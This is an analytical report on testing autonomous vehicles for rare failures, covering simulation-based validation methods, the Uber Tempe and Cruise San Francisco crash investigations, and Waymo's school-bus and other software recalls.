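A partial remedy is to draw some runs from ordinary traffic. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, which certifies safety-critical equipment, recommends this "defensive mixture". If a tenth of runs come from ordinary traffic that includes debris, no weight can exceed 10 and the estimate is correct on average. But debris crashes happen only once in four million ordinary runs, or once in 40 million runs of the mixture, so a developer who stops after 1,900 runs will almost certainly see none. DNV accepts that any guarantee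 from the method depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the assumed operating conditions.

### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

Choosing q by hand is practical for one cut-in but not for minutes of traffic with dozens of vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q. They used the method to test driving systems and left training them for later work.

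In the researchers' simulation, vehicles drove as people do in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that the vehicle posing the greatest threat would make a dangerous manoeuvre. Reinforcement learning penalised the network for crashes with large weights, because a few of these make the estimate noisy. The method is called "dense" because the researchers countered the curse of rarity by discarding every moment without a realistic chance of a crash. In a simpler experiment where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

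The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Random testing | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
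| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in ordinary simulated traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because some crashes carried much larger weights than others. The weighted results also matched ordinary simulation on crash types and severity. The same test traffic worked for a second driving model without retraining.

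In the track tests, a real Lincoln running open-source driving software reacted to virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues treated their simulated traffic as representative of real roads because they had built it from recordings. The usefulness of the speed-up therefore depends on how accurate that traffic is. They varied the road layout and the other vehicles' movements, two of the six layers in a standard description of a driving scene, and left others, such as weather, for later.

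*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor for testing that adds roadworks, weather, pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers define each hazard by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a rear-end hazard might become possible when a driver comes within 20 metres of a vehicle travelling at least 5 metres per second slower. The researchers adjust the probabilities so that the overall accident rate matches real crash statistics.

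Another successor trains on generated events. The University of Michigan's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses as well as crashes works better than training on crashes alone. Near misses are about 1,000 times as common in simulation, so a million runs that produce one crash would also produce about 1,000 examples of a car avoiding one. Tests at the university's Mcity track showed a 90% improvement in safety performance. The announcement doesn't define safety performance and elsewhere gives the figure as "up to 90%", so the size of the gain on public roads is unknown.

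### World models

A driving world model is a neural network that generates what the car's sensors would record next, given what the car does. Waymo built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, which learned from a large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate situations that are missing from driving data. Engineers can change the car's own actions, for instance to see whether it could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding. They can move other road users or redraw the road. They can also describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall, or ask for an entirely new scene. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

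According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses these worlds to train for unusual situations. It also describes them as a more rigorous safety benchmark, so it uses them for testing too. Waymo's announcement gives no figure for how much they have improved the system's driving.

### The argument that generation closes the coverage gap

If developers can produce rare situations at will, the coverage gap might seem to be a temporary problem. The argument needs four premises:

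1. Generators can produce every kind of situation that could cause serious harm on the road.
2. A response that works in a generated situation also works in the real one.
3. Developers can find the generated situations that the system handles badly.
4. Training on those situations removes the failures without causing new ones.

If all four premises are true, developers can find and fix every dangerous weakness before it appears on the road. The evidence is strongest for the premise that developers can find failures, because adversarial search finds them in large numbers. The other three are much less certain.

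#### Situations nobody thought to vary

Varying a list of properties can produce unexpected situations, but it cannot add a hazard missing from the list. In one of the crashes that Feng and colleagues generated, three vehicles boxed in the car by changing lanes and accelerating together, a combination that no engineer had scripted. Sun and colleagues call such results "unknown unsafe events", but each is a new combination of known elements. If nobody has defined a trigger for a mattress falling off a van, for example, combining other triggers will not produce that event.

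World models are developers' best way to generate situations that are rare in driving data. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that older simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect". Waymo's new model is a real advance because it also learns from general video, which contains animals, floods and fires that few driving datasets include. However, someone still has to request each rare scene, such as one with an elephant. A program could write the requests instead, but nobody would know how often each scene occurs in real traffic. Without that probability, p(x), a developer cannot calculate importance weights or tell how much of the real risk a million generated scenes represent.

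Developers can also argue that they do not need to generate every situation. A system that has learned to brake for many kinds of obstacle may brake for a new one, as Theodoridis and colleagues found when a model trained on edited images also braked for animals. The generator then has to cover fewer situations, but developers must rely on the system to handle the ones left out, which it may not do.

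#### Implausible scenes

If simulated pedestrians step off the kerb faster than a real person could, a driving system may learn to brake hard whenever someone stands near the road. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that generated data need careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic. Language models can also introduce errors. When Chandra Shekar and Arab had one write 200 scenarios as code, about 6% contained syntax errors, and the scenarios matched their descriptions with 91.5% accuracy.

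World models may be least reliable in the scenes developers most need them for. Yang, Chitta and colleagues point out in *ReSim* that models trained only on recordings of expert driving struggle to represent hazardous behaviour, because the recordings contain so little of it. Sun and colleagues write that generated videos increasingly violate physics as they get longer. Waymo's model is newer and was trained on much more than driving data, and the company reports that a more efficient version stays realistic over longer scenes. Even so, Waymo says that simulations made from real footage have the "highest degree of realism and factuality".

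Filtering out implausible scenes can also exclude dangers that occur on real roads. SPHINX rejects scenarios in which other vehicles break traffic rules, so that any crash is the tested policy's fault. It gives a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way as an example of what the filter should exclude, yet wrong-way drivers are one of the five kinds of scene in its results. Because real drivers break the rules, a filter strict enough to guarantee fair tests would remove many of the dangers a car has to handle.

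#### Systems tuned to the generator

A driving system trained on generated scenarios can learn the generator's patterns instead of learning to drive safely. This concern applies most to SPHINX, which also has the most impressive results. Before retraining, four driving models completed between 22% and 37% of dangerous scenarios without an infraction. After retraining on SPHINX's scenarios, they completed between 86% and 93%, compared with 58–70% for the better of two rival methods. But Do and colleagues built the test by pooling scenarios from SPHINX and its two rivals, so the retrained models were tested partly on scenes from the generator they had trained on, and all the scenes fell within the same five categories. The comparison with the rivals is fairer because the pool included their scenes too, but no outside test shows how much of the gain would remain on scenarios from other sources.

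*CriticalScenes* did include an outside test. One driving model, SparseDrive, improved greatly on it, which showed that the model had learned more than the generator's patterns. The other model, UniAD, hit stationary vehicles less often but had slightly more frontal and side collisions. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls this the "seesaw problem", in which training fixes one failure and later another side of it, or a new failure, appears.

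The Michigan team addresses the seesaw effect by training on a wider mix of events. Developers can also test on scenes from a second generator, though it may share the first one's mistakes.

#### Gains on real roads

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a result on real roads. The researchers rebuilt recorded drives, generated dangerous variations of them and used reinforcement learning to improve models already trained on recordings. On a driver-assistance system for mass-produced cars, this cut collisions in simulation by up to 45.5%. The researchers then drove about 200 km on real roads without a disengagement, meaning nobody had to take over from the system.

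A 200 km drive can reveal a gross error, but it is too short to measure safety. If the system needed a human to take over once every 67 km on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of finishing the drive without a disengagement. Feng and colleagues use an estimate that human drivers crash about once every 530,000 miles, so an ordinary driver would almost certainly have finished the drive without a crash too.

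Developers could evaluate a scene generator more quickly by comparing its scenes with failures that cars later have on the road. If a fleet recorded 40 new kinds of failure in a year and the generator had already produced 30 of them, it would have covered three-quarters of the kinds recorded. The other ten would show engineers what it had left out. The developer would have to finalize the set of generated scenes before the year began, because a failure is easy to reproduce once somebody has seen it.

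## What investigators found in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes

After two crashes, investigators used the cars' data to reconstruct what the software had done, often to within a tenth of a second. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her. In both cases the sensors had detected the pedestrian several seconds before the car hit her. Much of the harm came from rules that engineers had written, which more training data would not have changed.

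### Tempe: the last six seconds

The main account of the Uber crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a dry, street-lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

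| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
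| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Starts a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its past positions with a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of following that lane. An unknown object got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the software changed an object's class, it also erased the object's past positions. A few positions in a row would have shown that the woman was moving sideways, but the software kept reclassifying her and starting again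 with a single position. Even when it kept the same class long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane.

The software never classified the woman in the Tempe crash as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted that she would cross the road even if it had. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the measured movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

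When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule kept it from braking. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, without warning the operator, while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. The car then braked if it could still prevent the crash within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

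By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the hold began. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 30–35 mph, because the brakes needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force. After the crash, Uber removed the hold, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change to 20 metres per second cubed. With these changes and the same cap on braking force, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph if it had detected the danger just as late.

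The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be optimistic. However, Thatcham Research in the UK tested a real XC90 with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

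### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's inattention. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

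People are bad at watching an automated system that rarely fails, and the NTSB found that Uber had not done enough to address this. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, even though reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

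The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### San Francisco: before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian

Cruise commissioned the two main investigations of its crash and published them together (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both investigations and advised readers to assume they show Cruise in the best possible light.

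On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

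The robotaxi's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the software only checked whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other.

She landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the robotaxi's point of impact, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have narrowly missed her if its software had commanded braking at that moment. The software gave the command about half a second later, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.5 mph slower than before it braked.

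Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's own calculation of the last moment the robotaxi could have braked in time, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that moment and 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is more convincing, because it estimated that they need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, a total of more than 2.9 seconds.

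Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, before the Nissan hit her. It sped up because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less time to respond when she ended up back in the lane. Koopman argues that speeding up may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. NHTSA also investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after receiving two reports of crashes and finding two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

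### Why the robotaxi drove on

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, with her trapped underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. Exponent traced this to a chain of errors and design choices:

1. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the collision software used the tracked positions of objects just before the impact.
2. The woman was so close to the car and so low that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.
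3. The software registered a side impact. Cruise had programmed a milder response to this than to a frontal one, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have stayed where it was.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. However, its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept its position as a place to stop.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin, which triggered a fault response that stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that response, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging her.

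Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman uses the term "functional insufficiencies" for problems like this, where the parts work as built but the design cannot handle the situation.

Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the defect could make a car wrongly try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise left the field for the cause blank and wrote that its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

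### What Cruise told regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew the car had dragged the pedestrian. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the whole crash but did not point out the dragging. In three of them, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Koopman adds that the company's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

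California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that staff had meant to mislead anyone. However, its lawyers did not interview the officials who said that Cruise had kept information from them.

### Sorting the causes

Most of the technical causes were design rules, meaning choices that engineers had built into the software. Several others might have been coverage gaps.

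| Crash | Cause | Type | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Classification kept changing | Possible coverage gap | What the classifier trained on |
| Tempe | Software erased past positions and gave pedestrians no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Design rule | Why Uber's tests did not lead it to change this |
| Tempe | Software delayed and limited braking | Design rule | How many false alarms the delay prevented |
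| Tempe | Distracted operator, working alone with little supervision | Organisational failure | Whether a second operator would have prevented the crash |
| San Francisco | Software did not consider a collision between other road users | Design rule | Whether the training data included such collisions |
| San Francisco | Software lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her | Possible coverage gap | What the perception system trained on |
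| San Francisco | Software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | Design rule combined with a sensor blind spot | Whether Cruise had tested this case |
| San Francisco | Map mislabelled the edge of the lane | Map error | How the error got into the map |
| San Francisco | Car moved without waiting for a remote assistant | Design rule | Why Cruise chose this rule |
| San Francisco | Software did not recognise legs under the car | Probable coverage gap | Whether the training data included any such images |

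The software in the Tempe crash made little allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but probably not because of a coverage gap. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way. Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Its recordings therefore almost certainly included such crossings, and more recordings would not have given the software the missing goal. The classifier may still have had too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, but the NTSB did not report what it had trained on.

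The strongest evidence of a coverage gap concerns the legs under the robotaxi. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) says that Cruise had apparently not trained the software on images of legs under a car. This is plausible, because cars rarely record such images, but nobody has published the training data that could confirm it. Recognising the legs might have stopped the dragging. However, Exponent found that the software's difficulty classifying the woman did not contribute to its decision to pull over, because the collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian. It chose to pull over because it had her position wrong.

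None of the investigators documented a convergence failure, and neither the NTSB's report nor the published part of Exponent's analysis includes the training results needed to identify one. The changing classifications in Tempe could have come from poor training, too few examples or unclear sensor data, and the crash data alone cannot show which.

The investigators also did not show that a simulator had misled either company before its crash. But a reality gap could affect the companies' claims about their fixes. Uber used a simulation to show that its September 2018 software would have classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The new rules make this plausible, but a simulator with unrealistically clean sensor data would make the early classification look easier than it was.

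### Calling a crash an "edge case"

According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive called the San Francisco crash an "edge case" and an "extremely rare event" to justify keeping the fleet on the road. Staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable.

Cruise had decided that its cars could move after a side impact, even if they might have hit a person, without waiting for a remote assistant to check. This decision led to the dragging, and it covered far more than the exact events of this crash, which may never happen again. A Nissan had thrown a woman in front of the robotaxi, and she landed face down with one leg raised.

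If Cruise had instead made its cars wait, the robotaxi would not have dragged the woman, even though nobody at the company had foreseen the crash. But waiting would also have had drawbacks, since stationary robotaxis had already blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. Calling the crash an edge case hides this trade-off by shifting attention from Cruise's rule to whether anyone could have predicted what the Nissan did.

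The label is fairer for the robotaxi's first impact with the woman, which a human driver probably could not have avoided either. But Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have noticed hitting something and would have investigated before driving on.

Even a rare failure will recur if a fleet drives far enough. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) calls the crash a "singular incident". It also estimates that the company's collision software could be involved in a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 200 million miles would have between 2 and 20 such collisions.

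The woman hit in the Tempe crash was pushing a bicycle across a dark road with no crosswalk, but people on foot were clearly not unusual there. The city counted 66 pedestrians along a 500-foot stretch of the road in one day in June 2018, although an event at a nearby business probably raised the number.

After a crash, developers can ask whether the same rule would be dangerous in a more ordinary situation. Suppose a robotaxi turns across the path of a cyclist, who hits its side and falls under it, with no other vehicle involved. Even if the software correctly identified a side impact, Cruise's rule could still make the car pull over with the cyclist underneath.

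## School buses and other failures found after deployment

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. In Texas, it is illegal to stop and then drive on while the bus is still showing these signals. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and some did so after the company had updated its software to prevent it.

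### From Atlanta to a federal investigation

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out, as was its crossing arm, a bar that makes children walk well clear of the front of the bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm near children who were getting off, and drove down the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm.

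According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. This may explain why the car started to move, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the car then drove past the side of the bus where the stop arm was.

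A media report about the incident led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Lawyers for the school district, Austin ISD, listed them in a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to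 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

Four days later, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the letter (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). She asked whether the company would stop driving at those times, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Axios, 2025).

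### What the recall said had gone wrong

A robotaxi recall seldom involves a trip to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and had already installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, is therefore mainly a record of the fault and how the company corrected it. It describes a chain of events:

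1. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
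4. The car then moved off to clear the way, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The update prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way, and made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

On this account, the cars recognised the buses and stopped or slowed for them, so the fault was not a simple coverage gap. A feature that made sense on its own became dangerous when engineers changed another part of the system. The first event that Waymo linked to the fault happened on 22 September, eight weeks before every car had the fix. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault.

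Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Waymo may have failed to link some violations to the fault, or some may have had other causes. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and some did not stop first. The fault described in the recall report fits the cars that stopped and then moved off, but not those that drove past without trying to stop.

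### Incidents after the fix

Five of the 19 Austin violations happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the updates were not working, but the cars involved may have been running the old software. Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, and the last of the five violations happened on 14 November.

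An incident on 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the fix, is better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes a district official as saying that the bus had stood with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

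On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a company's remedy for a defect was adequate. NHTSA said it opened this one because most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also try to establish what caused those later incidents.

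Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that this is the company's own claim, and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. NHTSA's public filing omits the total number of incidents as confidential.

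Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA's earlier investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next 12, 60% of them would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. The later incidents show that the problem continued after 17 November, but the update may still have had an effect.

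Waymo's claim about citations also has limits. A car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, particularly where buses have no cameras, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

Human drivers also break this law often. Austin records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News, or roughly 194 a week over about 36 school weeks. Waymo cars committed about 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, which is about 0.8% of the violations. They did better than the average driver only if they accounted for more than 0.8% of all encounters with stopped buses. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars have encountered, but the answer is not public.

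### Why a familiar situation kept failing

A developer that treats "stopped school bus" as a single scenario can mark it as covered while leaving many variants untested. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo separately about passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, one that is doing so, and one that is finishing. The car can also approach from behind, from the front or from a side street. Its view of the signals may be clear or blocked, other drivers may be waiting or driving past, and a child may or may not be crossing. These five properties alone give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 variants. A system can handle the usual approach from behind perfectly and still fail in another variant. In Atlanta, the car came from a side street and, according to Waymo, the signals were out of its view.

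The fix may also have passed its tests because they included too few of these variants. Waymo released the update after what it called successful validation but did not describe the tests. If an update still fails in four of the 72 variants and engineers try 20 chosen at random, there is about a 26% chance that they see no failures. Replaying the incidents that led to the recall reveals even less about other variants, because engineers designed the update to correct those incidents.

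Simulation could also have missed the original fault if the simulated buses didn't behave enough like real ones. The cars moved off because their software calculated that they were in the way, and a simulated test would reveal this only if the bus triggered the same calculation. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether simulation missed the fault for this reason. NHTSA asked for every simulation, test and analysis related to the incidents, including the measures Waymo used to judge safety.

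People can make mistakes too, as the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) shows. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

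The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026, and the account does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Other cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive, but that is a guess. Giving higher priority to staying stopped would probably not have prevented this incident, because the car was already waiting and moved only after it received the wrong answer.

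The design of the question matters as well as the person who answered it. If the assistant wrongly says that a bus's signals are on, the car waits a little longer than necessary, but if the assistant wrongly says they are off, the car may drive past children. Waymo could reduce the second risk by making the car stay put unless its own sensors also show that the signals are off, but a car that falsely detected active signals would then block the road for longer. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had moved without waiting for a remote assistant, but the Austin incident shows that waiting for one does not guarantee safety.

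The evidence fits several different failures in the same situation better than a single fault that persisted after the fix. The recall report describes a conflict between two parts of the software, while the January incident involved a human error. Nobody has publicly explained the 1 December incident. NHTSA's query may show whether Waymo fixed the original fault and then ran into others, or only partly fixed it.

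### What other recalls have in common

Companies have recalled robotaxi software for a wide range of failures since 2024. The table includes one recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and five by Waymo, two of them from 2024.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed | Prediction of the pickup's path |
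| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | An empty car hit a utility pole in an alley at low speed | Low estimate of the damage the pole could do, and a map without a hard road edge |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Detection and avoidance of barriers |
| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | A robotaxi hit a car that had come out of a driveway and stopped | Prediction that the other car would keep moving |
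| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into a flooded section of road | Response to water that the car had detected |
| Waymo, July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered motorway construction zones | Recognition of the zones, and priorities between hazards |

The towed pickup is the closest to a classic coverage gap, because few recordings are likely to contain a vehicle towed the way it was. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software predicted the pickup's path wrongly because the pickup was facing one way and moving another. Two Waymo cars hit it within minutes of each other. A rare situation can cause several crashes when every car in the area runs the same software.

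Utility poles are common, and the car could detect this one. But the poles in the alley stood at street level, while most stand behind a kerb. Waymo changed both its software and its maps in the recall, so better training examples of poles may not have been enough.

Waymo's barrier recall also shows that a recall can be dated months after the danger ended. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is dated 12 May 2025 but covers software released before 7 November 2024. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), Waymo filed the recall during a 14-month NHTSA investigation of 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions and none with reported injuries.

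Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a flooding incident on 20 April 2026, in which an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but did not stop. The same day, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This was a sensible interim remedy because it did not require the cars to learn anything new. But it works only if Waymo can predict which roads will flood, and the company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

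The construction-zone recall is the most similar to the school bus failures. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway construction zones in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day and began updating the software in June.

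The measures taken after the Phoenix incidents did not prevent failures at another kind of closure four weeks later. The new software recognises construction zones better and weighs them more heavily against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. This last change is probably the most useful for untested variants, because it applies even when the detection is uncertain.

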